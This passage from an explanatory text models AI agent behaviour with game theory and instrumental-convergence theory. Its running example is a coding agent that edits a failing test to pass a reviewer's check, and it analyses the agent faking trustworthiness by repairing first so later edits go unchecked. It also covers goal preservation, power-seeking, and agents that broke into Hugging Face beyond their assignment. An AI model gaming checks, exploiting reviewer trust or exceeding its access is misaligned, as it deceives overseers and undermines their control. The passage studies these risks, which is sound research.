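| Agent edits the test | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Agent repairs the code | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The reviewer does well if it catches an edit or skips checking a sound repair. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other indifferent between its two options. The agent edits half the time and the reviewer skips one check in eight. Oddly, the agent's prize for an unchecked edit doesn't affect how often it edits. If the prize were 2 instead of 8, the agent would still edit half the time, but the reviewer would skip half its checks.

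Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 for players who make errors. Every player follows Boltzmann choice, and the utilities in the formula depend on how often the other players really take each action, errors included. Let p be the probability that the agent edits and q the probability that the reviewer skips. Editing is better than repairing by 8q − 1, and skipping is better than checking by 1 − 2p, so

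p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(8q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p))).

An equilibrium is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations. At β = 1, the agent edits with probability p = 0.843 and the reviewer skips with probability q = 0.335. A reviewer facing this agent loses 0.686 by skipping, which gives q = 0.335. Editing then beats repairing by 1.68, which gives p = 0.843.

| | Agent edits | Reviewer skips |
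|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.843 | 0.335 |
| β = 5 | 0.679 | 0.144 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Making both the agent and the reviewer more rational reduces the agent's editing from 84% to 68%, because the reviewer skips fewer checks. If only the agent improved, and the reviewer kept skipping a third of its checks, the agent would edit almost every time. A forecast for a new version of an agent therefore depends on whether the agents around it are improving too.

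QRE makes the strong assumption that each player knows exactly how error-prone the others are. Its equations can also have several solutions, in which case β alone doesn't determine the prediction. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports alternative solutions in six games for GPT-OSS.

### Reasoning a few levels deep

Level-k models drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

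The standard example is a game in which many people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player chooses 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to choose 33.3 and so chooses 22.2, and a level-3 player chooses 14.8. In the Nash equilibrium everyone chooses 0, but a player who chose 0 against players like these would usually lose.

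Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced cognitive hierarchy models in 2004. In these models, each player expects the other players to be a mixture of all the lower levels. In their version, the levels follow a Poisson distribution. If its mean is 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players and 1.125 level-2 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player then expects an average of (50 + 1.5 × 33.3) / 2.5 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

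| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Each level makes a different guess here, but in some games several levels choose the same action. In the review game, a level-1 agent expects the reviewer to skip at random, so it edits. A level-2 reviewer expects this and checks. A level-3 agent therefore repairs, a level-4 reviewer skips, and a level-5 agent edits again. A programmer who sees an edit can't tell from it whether the agent was thinking one step ahead or five.

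Modellers can also combine levels with random error. A level-1 agent with β = 1 believes the reviewer skips half its checks. Editing therefore looks better by 3, and the agent edits 95% of the time. Wright and Leyton-Brown's five-parameter model of human players also combined levels with random error.

### When the other agent's objective is unknown

The reviewer may not know whether the coding agent pursues P or working code (W). Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information. In John Harsanyi's standard treatment, chance first draws each player's type, which here is the agent's objective. The other players know only the probability of each type, and they update these probabilities as they see moves.

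Suppose the reviewer thinks W and P are equally likely. An agent pursuing W repairs the code whatever the reviewer does, except in 10% of projects, where it makes mistaken edits. An agent pursuing P has the utilities in the first table, and both it and the reviewer have β = 1. After each project, the reviewer learns what the agent did, even if the reviewer skipped the check. For now, the agent and the reviewer consider only the current project.

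| What the reviewer has seen | Probability of P | Reviewer skips next check | A P agent edits next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| One edit | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Two edits | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| One repair | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

An agent that pursues P edits more often when the reviewer is unsure of its objective (95%) than when the reviewer knows it (84%), because an unsure reviewer checks less often.

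The last row shows the problem with assuming that agents think only about the current project. After one repair the reviewer relaxes, and the next edit is much more likely to succeed. A P agent that looked ahead might therefore repair the first fault to earn trust. If such agents did this half the time, one repair would reduce the probability of P to 0.36 instead of 0.05. So a reviewer updating its beliefs has to consider what the agent would do if it knew the reviewer was drawing conclusions from its behavior.

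In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) solve a bluffing game with the same structure. Each player draws a private value from 1 to 6 and claims that value or a higher one. Challenging a bluff gains 4, and challenging an honest claim loses 2. In the equilibrium they found, players with a 1 claim 5 or 6 equally often, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A player therefore claims 6 honestly with probability 1/6 and as a bluff with probability 1/12. One third of claims of 6 are bluffs, so challenging them gains nothing on average.

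### Language models that don't mix

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, play both sides of the review game. Foster stated the payoffs in dollars, labelled the actions with neutral letters and did not mention code. The agent's top prize was 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount.

With the prize at 8 and reasoning switched on, the models in the agent's position chose the equivalent of editing in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People did so 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. QRE correctly predicts more edits when the prize rises, while Nash equilibrium doesn't. But if both players have the same β, QRE's predicted editing rate never exceeds 85%, whatever the value of β. A level-1 agent fits better, because it always edits at this prize.

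At a prize of 2, where a level-1 agent is indifferent between the two actions, the models almost always picked whichever action came first in the prompt. Gemma 4 did this in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so the models chose the two actions about equally often overall, which looks like perfect equilibrium play.

However, the models' written reasoning doesn't look like level-1 thinking. In the sample that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the equilibrium probabilities, then argued for picking one action. This is partly because the models can't randomise well unaided. When told to choose an action with a given probability, they nearly always chose the likelier one. A tool that returned random numbers largely solved that problem, but in the game Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the two higher prizes. Even with the tool available,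 four of the models were predictable enough that an opponent who had learned their habits could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

This probably explains a poor result for QRE in another large dataset. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5 in twelve two-by-two games whose equilibria all require mixing. The average KL divergence between the best-fitting QRE and the observed play was 0.009 nats for people and 0.243 for pairs of AI players, about 26 times as large. Their model, which allows a separate amount of error for each action, reduced the AI figure only to 0.235. Fitting each case separately and scoring it on the same data also favoured the models.

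QRE did better in a game with three actions whose only equilibrium needed no mixing. Some pairs of models played that equilibrium 98% to 99% of the time, which QRE with a large β describes well. Whether a game has a stable pair of actions seems to matter a good deal for forecasting.

### What a fitted β measures

In an early version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted β to language models' moves and treated the result as a score for rationality. They then audited their own work and withdrew many of the conclusions. Their data came from 1,855 games among seven models. These included the bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

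A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply left some reasoning models with no room to answer, and when that happened the software silently recorded a default move. In the prisoner's dilemma, 78% of Kimi K2's replies were empty, and the software counted each one as a defection. The first version of the paper had described Kimi K2's defections as strategic and well timed.

Five models gave usable data in the bluffing game, with fitted values of β from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same five models all had a β of essentially zero. A β of zero normally means random choice, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 99.5% of rounds. The zeros appear to result from the utility function the researchers assumed, which usually rates defection higher against a cooperative partner. The models kept cooperating, and because the fit didn't allow negative values, the lowest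 possible estimate was zero. The agent that always asked for help because of a false belief got a β of 0 for much the same reason.

The bluffing estimates have a similar weakness, because the assumed utility function rewarded players for the size of their claims and the actual game did not. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore interpret β only as a measure of how sharply a model's choices follow that assumed function. β also mixes the effects of the model's preferences and the sampling temperature, and they decline to compare it with estimates for people.

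Such comparisons also depend on the units of payoff. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites human estimates of 4 to 16 for utilities that run from 0 to 1. These become 800 to 3,200 when the paper converts them to a setting where typical values are half a US cent. Adjusting for the range of utilities in the bluffing game raises GPT-4o-mini's estimate from 1.11 to 3.80, just below the human range of 4 to 16. This does not establish a difference in rationality, because the games and the definitions of utility differ.

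β didn't help much with prediction either. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested several models on held-out games, predicting whether a player with a value of 3 or less would bluff. For GPT-4o-mini, a fixed bluffing rate had an average log score of −0.36, while QRE scored −0.69, the same as a coin toss. No version of QRE or equilibrium clearly beat the fixed rate for any model with reliable data. A better utility function might have helped QRE, but a forecaster should at least require it to beat a simple count of past bluffs.

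Even that count depends on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the instructions described the game as a story about claims and challenges, and about 65% when they gave only the payoffs. Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59% with both.

### Telling the levels apart

Level-k studies of language models are hard to interpret. Zhang and Sarkar cite Kader and Lee (2024), who put reasoning models at about three levels in guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people. But the classic games are widely described online, so a model may repeat a good answer it has memorized without doing the reasoning. In other games, such as the review game, different levels lead to the same action, so the action doesn't identify the level.

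In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed four games to avoid this. In one, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for choosing exactly 2 below the other, or 8 for choosing exactly 1 below. A level-0 player takes 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. A model could get these right just by subtracting 2 each time, so another game has a sequence that breaks the pattern: 20, 17, 14, 11, then 18.

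The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro at every level from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work out the level on its own. The table gives the range of the four models' accuracy, using the least noisy past moves.

| Game | Prompt describes the level | Model sees past moves |
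|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction where every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a prize of 20 | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Zhang and Sarkar also had another language model extract from each model's written reasoning what it expected its opponent to do. This let them check whether the model's action was a best response to that belief, even if the belief was wrong. When the prompt described the opponent's level, beliefs and actions matched closely at almost every level. Sonnet scored low mainly because it stopped one step early, though its individual best responses were usually correct. In the first game, it chose the exact action in only 49% of trials but was within one level in 99%.

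In some of the trials with past moves, the models' actions didn't match their beliefs about their opponents. Against the most sophisticated opponents, the models identified the opponent's level almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70, the level-0 action, when the correct answer was 50. A modeller who saw only the actions would have concluded that the models hadn't reasoned about the opponent at all.

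These experiments measure how deeply a model can reason when the task calls for it, which may differ from how deeply it reasons by default. A model that plays at level 6 against a level-5 opponent may play at level 1 against a stranger. To predict its move, the programmer needs to know both what kind of opponent it assumes it is facing and how many steps of reasoning it can manage.

### From one game to another

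A fitted parameter is most useful if it also predicts play in new games, as Wright and Leyton-Brown required of their models of people. The language-model studies above provide weaker evidence about this. Zhao and colleagues fitted each game separately. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared estimates from two games but didn't use one to predict the other. A β of 1.11 from the bluffing game would have been a bad guide to a prisoner's dilemma where the estimate was zero. Zhang and Sarkar didn't fit a parameter to each model, but their results are discouraging because the same four models inferred an opponent's level well in one game and hardly ever in another.

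Foster's three prizes allow a more modest check, since changing the prize gives a closely related game. At a prize of 4, Nash equilibrium predicts the agent will edit 50% of the time. QRE predicts 66% at β = 1 and 60% at β = 5, and a level-1 agent always edits. For 65 of the 72 prompts with a prize of 4 or 8, Gemma 4 chose the equivalent of editing in all 40 replies, so the level-1 prediction is by far the closest for this model. It also has no fitted parameters and assumes only that the agent expects its opponent to choose at random.

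## Predictions that hold across many possible objectives

Every prediction so far, including the level-1 prediction for the review game, has depended on the agent's utilities. Sometimes the programmer can't learn what they are, because the agent is new or its record fits several objectives equally well. The programmer can then ask what the agent would do under most of the candidate objectives.

The best-known prediction of this kind is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different objectives tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, and later writers added power. Most of the arguments assume a perfectly rational agent, so a forecaster needs to know which ones still hold for an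 agent that makes mistakes.

### Giving up or carrying on

Suppose the coding agent can give up at once, leaving the test failing, or carry on and later choose whether to repair the code, edit the test or ask for help. The programmer knows nothing about the agent's objective, and so treats the utilities of these four outcomes as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. A perfect maximiser gives up only if giving up is best, so it carries on with probability 3/4.

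If the agent makes random errors, the answer depends on where they enter. Suppose the agent compares giving up with the best of the three later outcomes, uses Boltzmann choice between the two actions, and makes no errors after that. For given utilities, it carries on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m − g))),

where g is the utility of giving up and m is the highest of the other three. The programmer then averages this over the possible utilities. Alternatively, the agent might use Boltzmann choice among the four final outcomes and then do whatever leads to the one it picked. Since the programmer has no reason to distinguish between the outcomes, each has an average probability of 1/4 at every β. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chances of carrying on are:

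| Where the error enters | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 10 | Perfect maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of first action | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Choice among final outcomes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An agent that makes mistakes at individual steps is closer to the top row, while one that settles on an odd aim and then pursues it competently is closer to the bottom row. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) compares turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination.

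The 0.75 in the bottom row is constant, but its meaning also changes. At β = 0, an agent carries on in 75% of its runs whatever its objective, while a perfect maximiser always carries on under three quarters of the objectives and never does under the rest.

All these figures depend on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If deleting the failing line and changing the expected value count as separate outcomes with independent utilities, the perfect maximiser carries on with probability 4/5 instead of 3/4, though the agent has not changed. This is the same problem as with the red and blue buses, and it has a similar solution, which is to give similar outcomes similar utilities.

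### Redirecting an imperfect agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of the result for perfect maximisers in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that optimal policies tend to keep options open in environments with certain symmetries. Turner and Tadepalli then found that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, only retargetable, meaning that a change of objective can redirect its choices.

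They explain this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose that a ghost kills the agent if it goes left, and that going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. An agent with a utility of 10 for dying, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple goes left. If we swap the utility of dying with that of either fruit, the agent goes right. Every objective that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival.

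A choice rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the utilities can turn any objective that makes A more probable into one that makes B more probable. If n rearrangements do this without producing the same objective twice, at least n times as many of the rearranged objectives favour B as favour A. For the coding agent, n is 3. Four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and a perfect maximiser gives up in 6 of these and carries on in the other 18.

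Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Examples include Boltzmann choice among final outcomes, taking the best of a few randomly drawn options, and choosing at random among all options that are good enough. The result even holds for an agent that minimises utility.

However, the theorem counts objectives, whereas a forecaster needs probabilities. Suppose the coding agent makes its errors in choosing its first action, and β is 0.1. Carrying on is still the likelier action under three quarters of objectives, but an agent with an unknown objective carries on with a probability of only 0.51. The count can also overstate the tendency to carry on. If the agent instead uses Boltzmann choice among final outcomes, and β is below about 1.1, carrying on is the likelier action under every objective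 with utilities between 0 and 1, because the agent is close to random and three of the four outcomes require carrying on.

The theorem also has conditions that a real agent may not meet:

- The objective has to affect the choice. An agent that gives up whatever its objective is not retargetable.
- The larger set of outcomes has to contain several copies of the smaller one, in the sense that swapping outcomes turns one into part of the other.
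- The modeller has to count the rearranged objectives equally. A developer who rewards passing tests has no reason to give equal weight to an objective that rewards failing them.
- The objective has to concern outcomes rather than actions.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the last condition with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player has five possible first actions. Suppose that only climbing down a ladder avoids death. Most objectives defined over outcomes favour climbing down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. But most objectives that reward the first action itself favour one of the other four, and the agent dies. A programmer who expects an agent to protect its future options is therefore assuming that its objective depends on the outcomes of its actions.

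Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents, since a useful method has to work for many tasks. In a post about the work, also titled *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner calls the earlier focus on optimal policies a "red herring" for AI alignment.

### What counts as a random objective

Philosophers have examined how much of instrumental convergence follows just from not knowing the agent's objective. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose utilities for different possible worlds are independent. The utilities all have the same expected value, and each is distributed symmetrically around it. A world includes the agent's own choices, so the agent may care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself.

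Under these assumptions, an agent that makes a single decision between two actions is equally likely to prefer either. It would also be equally likely to prefer giving up or carrying on if chance or another person picked among the three later outcomes. The 3/4 figure therefore comes entirely from the agent's ability to make the later choice itself.

One of the three tendencies Gallow finds is that, if the utilities follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action with many possible results averages over all of them, so that action is less likely to be the best option. The effect can be modest. In one illustration with three actions, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

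The agent also tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, the agent sees a different prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits. If there are ten prizes with utilities drawn from the same distribution, the first is the best with probability 0.1, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 0.9.

Finally, the agent tends to keep its own objective. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, and somebody offers to change its objective so that it will certainly choose a. Refusing lets it choose the better of two worlds, while accepting gives it a third. If all three utilities come from the same distribution, it refuses with probability 2/3. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't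 require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence with weaker assumptions about the objective. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, every region of possible utilities must have positive probability, and the agent must care about something. The utilities need not be independent. Under these assumptions, the perfect maximiser in the basic case still carries on with probability 3/4, as long as no two outcomes have the same utility.

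Once the agent makes errors, the shape of the distribution matters more. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please, which find nearly every outcome very good, from agents that are hard to please, which find nearly every outcome very bad. In an extreme case, suppose an easily pleased coding agent assigns a utility of 0 to one random outcome and 1 to the other three, while a hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. With errors in the first action and β = 2, the easily pleased agent carries on with probability 0.60 and the hard-to-please agent with probability 0.69. The easily pleased agent often has little to gain from more options because it would be content to give up.

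Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another offers and more, a perfect maximiser with an unknown objective is more likely than not to choose the first. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But most real actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Carrying on, for example, rules out the outcome of stopping now. For choices like that, Tarsney's general result guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to carry on as to stop.

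Some choices can't be ranked by power. Suppose an agent has two available actions and there are four possible outcomes. The first action lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent's expected utility | 1 | 5/6 |
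| Hard-to-please agent's expected utility | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants to rule out the single bad outcome, and the other wants to raise the chance of the single good one. Both agents satisfy the symmetry assumption, so a forecaster can't use symmetry to tell which choice is more likely. Excluding these extreme agents because they rule out most possible utilities wouldn't help, since Tarsney's assumptions allow distributions as close to them as we like. No definition of power can therefore predict the more likely choice in every situation unless the modeller knows something about how the agent got its objective.

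### From keeping options open to seeking power

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help with many aims, but trying to become one takes too much time and may not succeed. Suppose the coding agent is a perfect maximiser with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If carrying on reduces utility by 0.1, the agent carries on with probability 0.65 instead of 0.75. If it reduces utility by 0.25, the probability is almost exactly 1/2, so the agent is about as likely to stop as to carry on. We can't assume that such reductions would be negligible for a very capable agent because, as Gallow points out, what counts as a drawback depends on the agent's objective, which we don't know.

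A preference for more choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of the complete plans available to it begin with roulette, so an agent with a random objective is much more likely to play than to stop. A coding agent could similarly risk corrupting its workspace because the risky route leaves it more decisions to make.

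Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help people achieve many goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. So even if power is useful to an agent, further argument is needed to show that the agent will seek it, and still more to show that it will seek enough to disempower humanity.

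The mathematical results allow for agents that care about several things, since a single utility function can represent many concerns. Thorstad's point is better understood as an objection to the symmetry assumption. Training on human writing may make language models much more likely to dislike some outcomes than others. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused on moral grounds, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knowingly went beyond their assignment. The break-in was far from a bid for control over humanity, but it shows that agents may seek access they shouldn't have when it helps with their tasks.

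Tarsney considers the possibility that an agent might simply dislike seeking power. He replies that if we know nothing about the agent's objective, it is just as likely to like seeking power. He doesn't claim that the objectives of real AI agents are random, and his reply doesn't apply once we know something about an agent's objective. If a developer has trained an agent to respect limits on its access, liking and disliking power are no longer equally likely, though the developer may not know how well the training worked.

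The prediction is strongest when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney notes that nearly any expected utility maximiser would find this attractive, unless seeking it meant giving up a great deal or the alternative was already very good. When many agents compete and attempts to gain power are risky, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what any of them will do. A coding agent with one failing test is in this second situation, so a forecast of its next action needs a different basis.

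Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises another objection, that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the models here, an action promotes an objective if it raises expected utility. This definition makes the calculations possible, but the models don't cover agents that choose by something quite unlike expected utility.

### Predicting the result without the moves

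An agent's results are sometimes easier to predict than its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by copying them. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. *Vinge's Principle*, on the same site, says that as such a program gets stronger, we can be more confident that it will win but less confident about its next move.

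A thought experiment shows that an observer's forecast of a chess game's result can't be derived from her forecasts of the individual moves alone. The observer gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On each turn, her forecast is the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to do much better over the whole game. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably stronger than she realized if Deep Blue does.

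An observer with unlimited computing power could compute the outcomes her move probabilities imply and would notice the mismatch. Real observers can't, so Vingean uncertainty comes from their limits as well as the agent's. A score based only on individual actions would rate a model of Deep Blue and a model of RandomBlue equally, so a forecaster should also score predictions of final results.

In the coding agent example, at β = 2, the test ends up passing, through a code repair or a test edit, in 76% of runs if the agent pursues working code (W) and in 93% if it pursues easy passes (P). At β = 10, both figures are above 99%, but the W agent nearly always repairs the code, while the P agent usually edits the test. So as the agent improves, a programmer who can't tell which objective it has can become almost certain that the test will pass, but still not know whether the agent will repair the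 code or edit the test.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its objective, but a forecaster who doesn't know an agent's objective needs a result that many possible objectives would lead to, such as a passing test. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables, where we could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine is for.

In a simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, we know the best moves, so we can predict how a perfect player will move. In other situations, skill may not be enough to determine the result. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example. Each time the ball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Even a highly intelligent agent could not control where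 such a ball ended up if it could act only at the start, so knowing the agent's objective wouldn't help us predict the result.

### When the agent's limits break the prediction

An agent has no reason to keep options open if it can't use them. Suppose the fault is ten steps away and the coding agent knows it can search for only five. Carrying on then offers only two usable outcomes, so a perfect maximiser within that limit carries on with probability 2/3 instead of 3/4. If it could use only one of the three outcomes, the probability would be 1/2. An agent that expected to choose at random after carrying on would also have no tendency to carry on, because having more options wouldn't improve its choice.

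Some agents never discover their options. DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards outside that room couldn't affect what it learned, so it was not retargetable towards the rest of the game. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more widely. A tendency to keep options open may therefore appear only once an agent is capable enough, so its absence in a weaker version is poor evidence that a stronger version will lack it.

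The order of search can reverse the tendency. The satisficing agent in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem chooses at random among all acceptable outcomes, whereas Simon's takes the first acceptable option it finds. Suppose an agent of Simon's kind considers giving up first and accepts anything with a utility of at least 0.2. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives up in 80% of cases, however many better outcomes it could reach by continuing. Changing its objective often fails to redirect it, because it never looks at the alternatives. A strong habit has the same effect if an agent's default policy is to stop as soon as a test fails.

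An agent's limits can make predictions of results fail in a different way. The forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on its being strong enough to beat its opponent as well as on its objective. If a coding agent's small errors build up over a long job, knowing its objective does little to help predict where it will end up. A false belief can also make the predicted result wrong even when the predicted first action is right. For example, an agent that doesn't know the fault is out of reach will carry on, as predicted, and then fail to repair it.

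### Choosing which predictions to report

A programmer rarely has to treat the objective as completely random, and can usually do better by listing a few plausible objectives, weighting them by the evidence, and checking which predictions hold under all of them. Predictions often depend on how the agent got its objective, as Tarsney's example of the two kinds of power shows. An AI agent's objective depends partly on what its developers rewarded.

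Suppose the programmer gives W and P weights of 45% each and the remaining 10% to a third objective, avoiding blame (B). Under B, asking for help is worth 1, repairing 0.5 and editing 0. Giving up is worth 0 under all three. At β = 2 the predictions are:

| Prediction | W | P | B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on, with errors in the first action | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
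| Carries on, with errors among final outcomes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gets the test to pass, if it carries on and then uses Boltzmann choice | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Edits the test, if it carries on and then uses Boltzmann choice | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The programmer can report that the agent will carry on in about nine runs out of ten, because this is true for every objective on the list and for both kinds of error. A passing test is likely under W and P but not under B, and the programmer should mention this exception because the average of 0.79 does not show it. The average for editing does not match the probability under any candidate objective. It would be the right figure for a single bet if the programmer trusted the weights, but here it mostly reflects the guess that W and P are equally likely. Reporting 9% for W and B and 55% for P is more honest.

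The true objective may also be missing from the list. The programmer can allow for this by giving some weight to the random objectives from the start of this section. Under those objectives, the agent carries on with probability 0.61 at β = 2 when the errors are in the first action. Giving them a tenth of the weight lowers the forecast only from 0.88 to 0.85. The programmer should also repeat the calculation with other plausible values of β and with a smaller search budget, and drop any prediction that holds for only some of these settings.

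When the candidate objectives lead to different predictions about something important, the programmer may be able to change the situation so that the predictions agree. If the test file is read-only and the agent can't get around the restriction, it won't edit the test under any of the three objectives.

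## Where models of AI agents depart from models of people

A programmer who lists plausible objectives for a coding agent relies on long practice at guessing what people want. Most of the choice rules used to predict behavior from an objective also come from studies of people. Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how far such models apply to AI agents in *An Economy of AI Agents*.

Economists might have reason to apply their models of people to AI agents, but the two may behave differently. Economists assume that people optimise, and developers build AI systems by optimisation. Language models also train on economics textbooks and on accounts of how people behave. But there is still little evidence about how AI agents behave, and it soon goes out of date as new AI models appear. Small differences between an AI agent and a person can grow when many agents respond to one another. An agent may also optimise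 something other than what its developers intended, because a reward, like an employment contract, can't cover every case in advance.

The review game supports the point about interaction, since each player's errors changed how the other behaved. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to abandon the human models, because it is equally a reason to keep them. It seems more useful to ask which of their assumptions fail.

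### What the error model is for

Economists who model people's mistakes often want to help those people. If somebody pays for a gym and never goes, the economists want to know what she would choose on reflection, so they need an error model to decide which of her choices to discount. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar problem for AI agents that shop on people's behalf. An agent that misjudges its user's preferences buys the wrong things, just as if the user had made a mistake.

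At β = 2, a coding agent pursuing working code (W) edits the test in 9% of runs. If a person did this, a kind colleague would treat the edits as slips and help her avoid them. But the programmer needs the 9% figure to decide how closely to check the agent's work, and an edit does the same damage whether or not it was a slip. Whether an edit was a slip matters mainly for predicting how a better version of the agent would behave.

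A model of an AI agent can therefore leave open some questions that a model of a person has to answer. In return it has to be accurate about rare behaviour, which an economist estimating average demand can often ignore. (If AI systems turned out to have interests that mattered morally, somebody would also need to ask what an agent would want on reflection.)

### A thousand answers from one agent

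Researchers can't ask a person the same question a thousand times, because they would get bored and remember their earlier answers, so researchers usually pool many people's answers to a few questions. The random term in their models therefore combines each person's inconsistency with the differences between people.

With an AI agent, the programmer can separate the two. Suppose the programmer resets the coding agent 1,000 times, gives it the same failing test each time, and finds that it edits the test in 9% of runs. The margin of error is about two percentage points. The programmer then needs a choice rule only for situations the agent hasn't met.

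Running one model on the same prompt many times still samples only one agent in one situation. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) ran hundreds of fresh sessions with ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, and treated each session as comparable to a participant in an experiment. A hundred sessions give a precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but they are closer to asking one person a hundred times, with her memory wiped in between, than to asking a hundred people.

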